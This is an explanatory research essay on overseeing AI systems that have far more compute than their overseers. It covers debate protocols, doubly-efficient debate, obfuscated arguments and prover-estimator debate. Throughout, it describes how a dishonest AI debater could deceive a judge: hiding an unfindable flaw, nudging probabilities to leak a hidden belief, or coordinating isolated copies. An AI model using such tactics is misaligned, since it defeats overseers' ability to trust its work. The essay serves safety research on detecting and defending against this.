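# Overseeing an AI System That Has Far More Compute Than Its Overseers

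## The problem: who is weaker than whom, and what the honest side must achieve

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can check AI systems' work when it is too long or difficult to check directly. Most proposals give the human overseer some AI help. The task is hardest when the overseers, including their AI helpers, have far less computing power than the system they are checking and that system may be trying to deceive them. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a trusted verifier with limited computation that must solve tasks by questioning a stronger prover it cannot trust. The terms "verifier" and "prover" come from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. In work on AI, the verifier is usually a *judge*, a person or weaker model that gives the verdict, and the provers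 are *debaters*, powerful systems that argue for a claim. The *honest side* consists of the judge and any AI system that argues truthfully. The *adversary* is the system that may be lying.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports using a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work of rewriting Bun, a toolkit for JavaScript programmers, in the programming language Rust. The old version had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, from The Pragmatic Engineer, quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a full year to do the job by hand. Suppose a strong model produces a rewrite of that size and might have hidden something in it. An engineer has a few days to accept or refuse the code, with help from a smaller model that the engineer trusts. The engineer needs a way to check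 the strong model's claim that the new program does what the old one did.

### Three gaps

The honest side in this story can be weaker in three ways, and discussions of oversight often run them together.

The gap between judge and debaters exists in every version, because the engineer cannot work through half a million lines as the models can. The gap between honest debater and dishonest debater depends on who is helping. The two are equals if a second copy of the strong model attacks the code in good faith, but the adversary is much stronger if only the small model will do so. The gap between total budgets is the difference between what the adversary can spend and what the honest side can spend, counting the judge and helpers together.

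Some invented figures show how far these can come apart. Let the adversary have 1,000 units of compute and the judge 1.

| Who helps the judge | Adversary to judge | Adversary to each honest debater | Adversary to whole honest side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One debater with 1,000 units | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 | about 1 to 1 |
| One debater with 10 units | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | about 91 to 1 |
| A hundred debaters with 10 units each | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | about 1 to 1 |
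| Nobody | 1,000 to 1 | no honest debater | 1,000 to 1 |

The judge's position looks the same in every row, so if a weak judge has successfully overseen a strong model, we can't tell from that alone which row the case belongs to. The hundred small debaters together have as much compute as the adversary, but they may still fail where it succeeds, because some computations consist of steps that must be done in order and can't be split among them.

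Most work on debate belongs to the top row. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two AI models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that both assumptions may be unrealistic. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that if one debater is sure to be truthful, the judge already has a powerful AI model as an ally, whereas oversight matters most when nobody knows which models to trust.

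Compute, the number of operations a system can carry out, is also different from capability, which is how well the system performs. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures the capability gap between overseer and overseen in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. An Elo gap can't be converted into a ratio of compute, because a well-trained small model can beat a badly trained large one. Extra capability does not always help, either. The paper gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where two superintelligent players draw every game.

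An information gap is a different problem from a lack of computing power. More computing power would help a judge who can open a file but cannot follow the code, but not one who isn't allowed to open the file. This matters when interpreting experiments because, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, empirical studies of debate often use judges who lack the decisive evidence.

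### The debate game

Most of this literature descends from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a proposal by researchers at OpenAI to train AI systems on a debate game. Two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum. The debaters may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either one to lie.

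Debate depends on the conjecture that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The reasoning is that a false claim needs support, the support must itself contain something false, and an opponent has to expose only one such falsehood. Irving and colleagues treated the conjecture as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. They also wanted the debaters to be roughly equal in strength, because a debater who is too strong may tell lies that the other cannot refute. They thought training would ensure this, since a single model can play both sides.

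*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate over a large software change might go. The reviewing debater claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The coding debater traces the function through and defends the result. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to an outside library, saying that the library does not behave that way. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the code. The debate followed only one of thousands of possible lines of argument, and it reached the right one because the reviewer knew where the problem was.

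The only experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the digit and committed to a label, one true and one false, then took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. That fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a false label in advance, which suggests how much a liar gains from being able to change its story. The experiment did not test a liar with more compute than its opponent, since both debaters used the same search method with the same 10,000 trial continuations per move. The judge was weaker than the debaters because it could not see the picture, and Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they had used this gap in knowledge as a substitute for a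 gap in reasoning ability.

### Halving a disputed computation

When a computer can settle a question step by step, an exact procedure can find the flaw. Suppose the debaters disagree about what the rewritten program outputs for some input after 1,048,576 elementary steps. Alice, who defends the program, says it gives the right output, and Bob says it does not. They agree on the machine's starting state.

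Alice must now state the contents of the machine's memory at the halfway point, after step 524,288. Bob says which half of the run contains the error. If Alice's midpoint is correct, the second half must contain an error, since it starts from a correct state and ends in a wrong one. If the midpoint is wrong, there must be an error in the first half for the same reason. Alice then states the memory at the midpoint of the half Bob chose, and they repeat the process. Each round halves the disputed stretch, and 1,048,576 is 2^20, so one step remains after 20 rounds. The judge carries out that step and sees who was right. If Alice had told the truth throughout, neither half would have contained an error for Bob to choose, and the judge would have found the last step correct.

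Irving and colleagues used the same method to count prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. Bob picks the half where the count is false, and they repeat this until the range holds a single number, which the judge tests. The judge also does some addition and subtraction. The time needed to count the primes directly grows exponentially with the number of digits.

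In a variant that requires even less of the judge's attention, Alice writes out every intermediate result at once and Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a circuit of *s* logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which give the location of the gate Bob points to, its value and the values of its two inputs. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. But Alice has to write down a million values, and Bob has to know which one is wrong.

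Both procedures need a computation that runs the same way every time. If each step involves chance, a dishonest Alice can pick the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the argument in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

### What it means for the honest side to win

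Much of what the engineer wants to know depends on human judgement rather than arithmetic, such as whether an error message is clear enough or whether a change of behaviour would annoy users. Theorists model such judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers that anyone may query but nobody can look inside. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a review of research on caffeine and learning that must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Each "is this study clearly flawed?" is a query to the oracle. When a debater makes the query, it predicts what a person would answer. When the judge makes it, a person has to answer, so the number of judge queries measures how much human time the debate takes. In this model the person's answers are correct by definition, but if a debate ends on a question people reliably get wrong, the verdict will be wrong whatever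 the debaters can compute.

A good protocol is *complete*, meaning an honest party can get a true claim accepted, and *sound*, meaning the judge rejects a false claim with high probability whatever the dishonest party does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines both properties for debate. When the claim is true and Alice is honest, the judge must accept with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. When the claim is false and Bob is honest, the judge must accept with probability at most *s*, whatever Alice does. Soundness in debate therefore depends on Bob being honest, and neither guarantee applies if both parties are dishonest. The paper requires *c* to be above one half and *s* below it, so that repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can make errors as rare as desired.

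Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness by how much computing power the cheating prover has. *Statistical soundness* holds even if the prover has unlimited compute. *Computational soundness* holds only if the prover's running time stays within ordinary bounds, and it usually rests on the belief that some mathematical problem is too hard for such a prover to solve. Relying on computational soundness is therefore risky for an honest side with much less compute than its adversary, and the risk may have grown recently. Guan and colleagues cite AI-discovered results, still under review when they wrote, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. If those results hold up, they also give a faster algorithm for a problem underlying elliptic-curve cryptography.

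Completeness and soundness cover only the verdict on the disputed claim, so even when the verdict is correct, a debater may influence the judge's other beliefs. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them for its own reasons. An AI could be right about every bug in the code and still select and order its points to steer the engineer's opinion on something else. In the paper's model, each round may allow very little of this influence, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

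### Debate and PSPACE

The best-known theorem about debate concerns which questions it can settle. Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater may offer a solution for the judge to check, the judge can handle NP, the class of puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify once somebody has found them. Letting a second debater reply adds another level, and each further statement adds one more. With *q* as the question and *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on as the debaters' alternating statements, Alice can win exactly when

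∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, Alice has an answer, and so on until *H* says yes. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this form can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem. A novice who knows the rules can watch two perfect players and see who wins.

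A second debater also helps when the computation may consult an arbitrary oracle, such as human judgement. Without an oracle, one untrusted prover is enough to convince a polynomial-time verifier of any fact in PSPACE. Chen and colleagues explain that this classical theorem fails once the computation may consult an arbitrary oracle, but the theorem about debate still holds.

The weak judge gets all this from debaters that play perfectly, which can take enormous computation. Irving and colleagues allowed their models "arbitrary computational power", and they called the complexity results analogies. The theorem requires unlimited power only for the honest debater, because soundness already covers every possible liar. In the halving procedure, twenty rounds settle a dispute over a million steps, and a hundred rounds settle one over 2¹⁰⁰ steps with little extra work for the judge. But Bob, the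 honest debater, can choose the faulty half only by knowing the true state at the midpoint, and a machine that performs a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to complete the run.

If only Alice has that power, she can alter a single step somewhere in the run and report every later state consistently with the alteration, so that exactly one half is faulty in each round. Bob can run only 2⁴⁰ steps, which takes about 18 minutes on the same machine. He may have to guess which half is faulty until the disputed stretch shrinks to that length, which takes 60 rounds. His chance of guessing right every time is about one in a billion billion.

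Debate between equals with finite compute is not safe either. *Debate update* describes trials with human debaters in which dishonest players often built arguments with a flaw that their opponents could not find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the later theory to that discovery. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the model with unlimited computation leaves open whether lying gains an advantage once computation is finite. When the honest side has less compute than its adversary, the question becomes what happens if only the adversary has the power that the theorem gives to both.

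## Theorems in which an efficient honest debater beats an unlimited opponent

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates that an honest debater can win with a limited amount of computation, however much its opponent has. They called the approach *doubly-efficient debate*, because the judge and the honest debater must both run efficiently. The idea comes from earlier work on delegating computation, in which a weak machine hands a program to a stronger, untrusted one and checks the result with much less computation than it would need to run the program.

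Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a contract written by a language model. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but having experts read each draft in full would be far too expensive. The researchers wanted a debate in which a person reads only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

### Why the opponent's compute drops out

Let *T* be the number of steps it takes to solve the problem without having to convince anyone. A protocol is measured by the honest debaters' running time, the judge's running time, and the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle that represents human judgement. The definition fixes one honest strategy for Alice, who argues that the answer is yes, and one for Bob, who argues that it is no. Both strategies must stay within the time limit, but completeness and soundness must hold against opponents with unlimited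 running time.

The definition requires a single honest strategy that wins against *every* adversary. A weaker definition would require only that for each adversary, some honest strategy wins. The honest side might then need a different strategy for each opponent, and a larger compute budget against an opponent with more compute. Under the actual definition, the honest budget depends on *T* and is fixed before the opponent is chosen, so the guarantee covers an adversary with a thousand times the honest side's compute.

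Such a guarantee is possible because the protocol makes the adversary present its case in a form that the honest debater can check. Extra compute lets the adversary choose more carefully among false accounts, but this doesn't help if every false account contains an error that the honest debater can find in about *T* steps.

The theorems therefore don't depend on the ratio between the adversary's compute and the honest debater's, or on the ratio between the total budgets. They do require the honest debater to have enough compute for the task. For example, they cover an honest debater with 10 units of compute facing an adversary with 1,000 if the task takes 5 units, overheads included, but not if it takes 500. For the same reason, they don't apply to the Bob who could run only 2⁴⁰ steps of a 2¹⁰⁰-step computation.

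The table gives the resources needed in the three main theorems. *S* is the amount of memory the computation uses, *l* is the length of a question to the oracle, and *K* measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers. O(*T* log *T*) means at most a fixed multiple of *T* log *T*.

| Theorem | Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's questions to the oracle |
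|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Repeated halving | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| 5.3 | Full transcript, one step checked | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| 6.2 | Uncertain human answers | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) |

### Writing out the whole computation

Theorem 5.1 uses the halving procedure, and its weakness is that the judge has to read so much. For a program with a million steps and a billion bits of memory, the judge has to look at about 20 snapshots of the whole memory, or 20 billion bits. Theorem 5.3 removes the dependence on memory by using the variant in which Alice writes out the entire transcript at once and Bob names one step he claims is wrong. Bob also lists the earlier entries that the step reads, so that the judge can look them up and carry out the step. Alice wins if her entry is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

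If Alice is honest, every step follows from the entries it reads, so Bob loses wherever he points. If she is lying about the final result, her transcript must differ from the true run somewhere. The first entry that differs can't follow from the earlier entries, because those are all correct. Bob can find that entry by running the program once.

Bob could also check each step of Alice's transcript against the entries it reads, and divide this work among many helpers. An honest side made up of a hundred small debaters could therefore share the checking once the adversary has written down all the steps, even if they couldn't have shared the computation itself because its steps have to happen in order.

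Because the judge reads only a tiny part of the transcript, the protocol belongs to a wider class of debates with *cross-examination*, in which each party can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that with language models, this could mean running several copies, or clearing the earlier messages from a model's context before questioning it again. Isolation stops a liar from adjusting its story. If Alice learned that Bob had challenged step 400,000, she could change her account of the earlier steps to make that step follow from them, but a copy that doesn't know about the challenge can't do this.

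Sometimes Alice must also find something, such as a proof or a plan, before there is anything to check. The theorems for this case assume that the honest debaters are given the proposed solution, and count only the computation needed to check it. This greatly helps a weak Bob. If a strong Alice searches for a year and produces a design with a supporting argument that takes an hour to check, Bob needs only that hour. It doesn't help a weak Alice, who can't defend a solution she can't find. If only the adversary can find good solutions, the honest side can still reject its bad ones, but rejecting them doesn't show that no good solution exists.

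### When people would give different answers

The transcript protocol assumes that each step has one correct result, but steps that depend on human judgement rarely do. For example, the review of research on caffeine and learning excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and people will disagree about which flaws are clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model each judgement as random, as if the judge had asked a randomly chosen person.

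Alice now claims that the plan, carried out with such answers, gives a yes at least two thirds of the time. The debate builds the transcript one entry at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is a yes. When the question is whether a study has a clear flaw, this is her prediction of the share of people who would say so. Suppose she says 75%.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. Each number comes from a separate copy that hasn't seen the other number.
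3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so that 0.83 and 0.46 give 0.29. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the entry is a yes. Here 0.29 is below 0.75, so the transcript records a flaw and the review leaves the study out.
4. Bob can stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then puts the question to many people. If the share who say yes is close enough to Alice's figure, she wins, and if not, Bob does.
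5. If Bob never objects, the last entry is the verdict.

Adding the numbers prevents a liar from choosing convenient random outcomes, because the result is random as long as one of the two numbers is random and independent of the other. An honest debater needs a good source of randomness, since an opponent with enough compute might predict the output of an ordinary pseudorandom generator.

A liar could still shade every probability by an amount too small for Bob to notice. Over *T* steps, errors of about 1/*T* each can add up to a large change in the outcome. Theorem 6.2 therefore applies only to computations with limited sensitivity. A computation *M* is *K-Lipschitz* at an oracle *O* if, for any other oracle *O′* and every input *x*,

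|P[*M* says yes to *x* using *O*] − P[*M* says yes to *x* using *O′*]| < *K* × (the largest difference between *O* and *O′* in the probability of a yes to any one question).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of summarising a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. The first is the average, which barely changes if each person's probability of saying yes changes slightly. The second is whether the number of yeses is odd, which can change much more. If 1,000 people are all certain to say no, the number of yeses is zero, so the result is never "odd". If each person instead has a 0.1% chance of saying yes, the result is "odd" about 43% of the time. *K* is therefore at least about 430 for the second method, whereas for the average it is about 1. Chen and colleagues make a similar assumption in their work on proofs with a single prover, on the grounds that human judgement is error-prone,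 so a result that changes when a few answers change isn't very meaningful.

This condition limits how much Alice can gain by lying. Let *d* be 150*K*, rounded up. If Alice misstates a probability by much more than 1/(2*d*), Bob will almost certainly dispute it and win. If she keeps every probability within 1/*d* of the truth, she is in effect running the honest plan with a slightly different oracle, which changes the chance of a yes by at most *K*/*d*, or 1/150. Without any misstatements, a false claim has at most a 1/3 chance of a yes. Adding 1/150 for small misstatements, and 1/25 and 1/50 for sampling errors, gives exactly 2/5, the soundness figure in the theorem. When the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5.

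### How large a "constant" number of judgements can be

If *K* stays fixed as *T* grows, the number of human judgements also stays fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conference slides informally describe the theorem as requiring "only O(1) queries to human judgement". In the published protocol, when Bob disputes a probability, the judge draws 192*d*² log 100 samples of human judgement, all of them answers to the same disputed question. When *K* = 1, *d* is 150, so the judge draws about 19.9 million samples if the logarithm is natural, which fits the proof.

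The number is so large because the protocol requires great precision. In the caffeine example, Alice's 75% stands in a dispute only if the judge's sample comes within 1/600 of it, between about 74.83% and 75.17%. For this test to be fair, the judge must estimate the true share to within 1/1,200. The number of samples grows with the square of the precision and with the square of *K*, so *K* = 10 would take about 2 billion judgements.

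A person who carried out the plan would make at most *T* judgements, and a single run would give the right answer more than two thirds of the time, compared with the three fifths guaranteed by the debate. With the printed constants, the debate saves human effort only if the plan requires more than about 20 million judgements. Reducing the chance of a wrong verdict below 1% would take a majority vote over roughly 130 debates, and each could bring a new dispute.

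The constants are not optimised. Hoeffding's inequality, a tighter standard bound on sampling error, would reduce the figure of 20 million to about 3.3 million for the same precision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and advise readers who are unsure to trust its constants, which differ from the published ones. The 20 million therefore indicates the scale of the published protocol and is not a minimum for debates of this kind.

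The Lean proof also covers less than the paper. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, it proves that the protocol gives correct verdicts, but it counts only oracle queries as time and doesn't cover memory. The random draw comes from outside the debate instead of from two isolated copies, so the proof doesn't verify that part of the published protocol. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step".

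### What the honest side must be able to do

The theorems apply only to computations that a person could check by reading the entire transcript, given enough time. Plenty of work on a large software project might qualify, but a model's prediction that a design will cause trouble later might not, if nobody can break it down into steps that people would accept. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an efficient honest strategy exists for computations that a powerful AI could carry out but that have no transcript a person could check.

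This condition also affects how much compute the honest debater needs, because *T* counts the steps of the checkable route. A strong model may reach its answer by a much shorter route that no person can follow. The honest debater still has to cover the checkable route, so it may need more compute than the adversary used to find the answer.

Both honest debaters must also predict human judgement extremely well. In the theorem, their predictions match the oracle exactly, and they draw even more samples than the judge does. For a plan with 1,000 steps and *K* = 1, the published strategy uses up to about 50 million simulated judgements per step, or 50 billion in total. These take computing time but no human time.

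The problem is more serious if the simulated people differ from the real ones. Suppose the true share is 75% and an honest Alice's model of human raters predicts 76%. A dishonest Bob disputes her figure, the judge finds that it is wrong by more than 1/600, and Alice loses although the claim she was defending was true. An honest Bob with the same faulty model would dispute a correct 75% and lose too. A weaker honest debater is likely to be a smaller model, and smaller models may well predict people less accurately. The theorem removes the adversary's advantage in compute partly by assuming that the honest debater understands people at least as well as the adversary does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may give the debaters too much power, and ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

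Questions that people consistently get wrong also remain a problem, because the model allows for random disagreement but not for shared mistakes. The slides list debaters who exploit such questions as a problem for future work.

The separate copies must also be isolated from each other. If they could communicate, they could agree on a revised story after a challenge or choose their "random" numbers together. Clearing a model's context removes one channel between its copies, but shared files and tools could provide others.

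These requirements still apply after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose training the debaters against each other, with people answering the judge's questions. Once the system is in use, the debate continues without people, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. Soundness then depends entirely on Bob. The theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists within the time limit, but training must still produce a Bob that plays it.

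### How little of the transcript the judge has to read

People's time may run out before computing time does. In a 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied how much of the judge's time a debate requires. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debaters' statements together, to be sure of the right verdict, regardless of how long the debate is.

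The bound of log₂(*s*) + 3 bits applies to a circuit of *s* logic gates. The paper's main theorem extends the method to every problem that debate can settle efficiently. After any debate with a polynomial-time judge, Alice also writes out every step of the judge's computation, and Bob points to one step. A new judge checks only that step, without reading the debate. For an input of *n* bits, the new judge reads at most a fixed multiple of log *n* bits.

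No method can do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits one at a time, deciding after each where to look next, has fewer than 2^*k* possible places to look. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, every bit must be among those places, so *k* must be at least log₂(*n*). A judge who chooses at random where to look, and may be wrong a third of the time, can save at most about three bits.

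The paper says the new judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, whatever the complexity of the problem. This is close to the minimum, since log₂ of a million is about 20. The guaranteed number depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. If that circuit had *n*² gates, the new judge would read up to 43 of the million bits, and with *n*³ gates it would read up to 63.

The paper assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, which is a much stronger assumption than in doubly-efficient debate, and it leaves open what happens when they are not. This matters little for a single circuit, where honest debaters only need to evaluate the *s* gates, but it matters a lot for the general theorem, because honest debaters may need exponential time for some of the problems it covers. The results also don't cover questions of human judgement. The judge reads a few bits and applies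 a rule of logic, which is much easier than deciding whether a study has a clear flaw.

### What the judge learns besides the verdict

All these guarantees concern who wins the debate. In September 2026 Holland and colleagues measured how much else a debater can convey to the judge while still winning, using the protocol for uncertain human answers. For example, a debater might prove that a bridge is unsafe using true evidence chosen to also suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

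In the mathematical version, Alice knows a hidden fact that is either +1 or −1 and has nothing to do with the verdict. At every step she works out the honest probability and shifts it by a small amount Δ, up if the fact is +1 and down if it is −1. This biases the entries in the transcript slightly in one direction, and a judge who looks at enough of them can work out the hidden fact.

If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), the bias changes Alice's chance of winning by no more than about 1.3 percentage points. The leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until the judge has learned a sizeable part of what there is to learn. With *K* = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps, so the leak would be slow by this route. But Alice can only nudge probabilities in this model, while a debater who writes ordinary prose has far more choice over what to mention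 and how to phrase it.

More compute can let Alice bias her probabilities further without Bob disputing them. Bob disputes a probability when it differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2*d*), or 1/300 when *K* = 1. Both estimates contain sampling noise, which sometimes makes a smaller bias large enough to dispute. More samples reduce the noise, so biases closer to 1/300 go undisputed. At a bias of almost 1/300, Δ²*T* reaches 1 after about 90,000 steps instead of 5.8 million. Holland and colleagues give both debaters the same number of samples, so their result doesn't separate the effect of giving Alice more compute from that of giving it to both debaters. If only Alice takes more samples, Bob's estimate stays as noisy as before. Even so, extra compute that doesn't help Alice win a false verdict can still help her influence the judge's other beliefs.

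A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge a pattern as well as a single step. He can claim that Alice's probabilities have leaned in one direction over the last *W* steps, and the judge samples all those steps and adds up the differences. Random errors tend to cancel in the sum while a steady bias accumulates, so the test can detect a bias of 1/(*d*√*W*). A debater with a steady bias of at least this size wins with probability at most 1/150, and an unbiased Alice defending a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5.

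The debaters' work at each step stays the same, but the judge's work grows quickly. Detecting a bias of 1/(16*d*) takes a window of 256 steps. With *K* = 1 and the published sample sizes, one challenge then requires about 11 billion human judgements. A window covering the whole debate would almost eliminate this kind of leak, but the judge would then be checking every step, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

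The challenge also works only as a deterrent. Alice loses the debate, but the judge has still seen the transcript, so she may accept the loss if she cares more about spreading the hidden fact than about winning. Holland and colleagues claim protection only against the steady bias they studied. If Alice raised some probabilities and lowered others in a pattern that an observer knew in advance, the differences would cancel within the window and Bob's new challenge would fail.

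## Flaws the honest side cannot locate, and protocols that answer them

Doubly-efficient debate protects a weak honest debater only if Alice writes out every step of the computation, which may take far too long. Recursive debate is shorter because Alice expands only what Bob disputes. She breaks her claim into a few sub-claims, Bob disputes one, and she breaks that one down in the same way, until a person can judge what is left. The result therefore depends heavily on Bob disputing the right sub-claim at each level.

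A dishonest Alice can often arrange the tree so that Bob doesn't know where to look for the flaw. An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, even though both know it is there.

### Arguing that a composite number is prime

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number *x* that is the product of two very large primes, say of 300 digits each. A computer can quickly show that *x* is composite without finding either factor. If *x* were an odd prime, 2^(*x*−1) would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *x*. For 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test is a more reliable version of this test. Finding the factors of *x* is much harder, and the RSA encryption system depends on that difficulty.

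Alice claims that *x* is prime anyway. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the numbers from 2 to √*x* into two halves and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor *x* to find out which one, so he guesses. If he picks the wrong half, everything Alice claims from then on is true. When they get down to a single number, the judge divides *x* by it, finds a remainder and rules for Alice. With primes of this size the debate lasts about 1,000 rounds, and Bob would have to guess right in hundreds of them.

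Neither Alice nor Bob knows where the flaw is, and Alice needs no more compute than Bob. Bob can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument.

A debater can use logic to build such arguments about other subjects. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a rewritten program behaves like the old one. She finds a statement *A* that seems as likely to be true as false, perhaps about how the old program rounds numbers. Her two sub-claims are "*A*" and "if *A*, then the programs behave alike". Exactly one of them is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false. If she chooses later statements with some care, she can repeat this until there is one false sub-claim among a thousand true ones. Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, later wrote in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator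 Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) that this method may not work for arbitrary claims once debaters' knowledge has some structure.

### Why a full transcript is safe

Alice couldn't hide a factor of *x* in a full transcript, because she would have to list every candidate with its remainder, and Bob could check the entries until he found the false one. But the list would have about 10³⁰⁰ entries, which is too many to check in practice.

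Ordinary AI work may present the same choice on a smaller scale. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers how recursion could help when a model's route to an answer is much shorter than one a person can check. Suppose the model takes 1,000 steps and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000, so that a full transcript would have a million entries. In a two-level debate, one debater, Alice, writes down her 1,000 steps, the other, Bob, picks one, and Alice expands only that step, for a total of about 2,000 entries. But if neither debater can tell which step is wrong, Bob has to ask Alice to expand all of them, and the transcript again has a million entries.

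One remedy in the same post lets Bob test whether Alice would notice a flaw if there were one. For example, Bob could multiply two secret primes and ask Alice which half of the range contains a factor of the product. He knows the primes, so he can check her answer. If she can't answer, the judge has little reason to trust her when she says that neither half contains a factor of *x*. According to the post, this approach works for some kinds of problem and fails for others.

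### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' other remedy is to stop asking Bob to point to the flaw. In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob only gives probabilities that the sub-claims are true, and Alice must show that his probabilities are wrong. The first version, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who joined as co-authors found and fixed the error, and the paper's July 2026 revision contains the corrected protocol:

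1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is. The protocol draws a yes or no with that probability. Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into *q* sub-claims. A rule agreed in advance, such as "all must hold" or "most must hold", settles the claim once the truth of the sub-claims is known.
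3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. The protocol draws one combination and applies the rule to it. If Bob gave the claim a 20% chance but his view of the sub-claims implies 60%, Alice gains on average by having said that 20% was too low.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's probability for it carries over, and they return to step 2.
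5. After *d* levels a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice gains if she correctly said in which direction Bob's probability was wrong.

Alice loses points if she names the wrong direction, and Bob loses whatever she gains. Each stage's stakes are ρ times those of the stage before, where ρ measures how stable an argument must be. With ρ = 4 and a single level, the opening reward is worth up to 1/16, the consistency check up to 1/4 and the human judgement up to 1.

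Suppose Alice claims that a program works because all ten of its modules work. In fact exactly one is faulty, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows the program is faulty, so he gives her claim a probability of 0 and she earns nothing at the start. He then says that exactly one module is faulty and that each is equally likely to be faulty. This is consistent with his probability of 0, and it gives each module a 90% chance of working. Alice picks a module, and nine times out of ten it works, so on average she gains nothing by calling 90% too high or too low.

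Bob needs to give probabilities for whole combinations of modules here. If he treated the ten modules as independent, each with a 90% chance of working, he would imply a 35% chance that they all work. Alice could then exploit the contradiction with his opening figure and earn about 0.09 on average, more than the 1/16 the protocol guarantees to an honest Alice.

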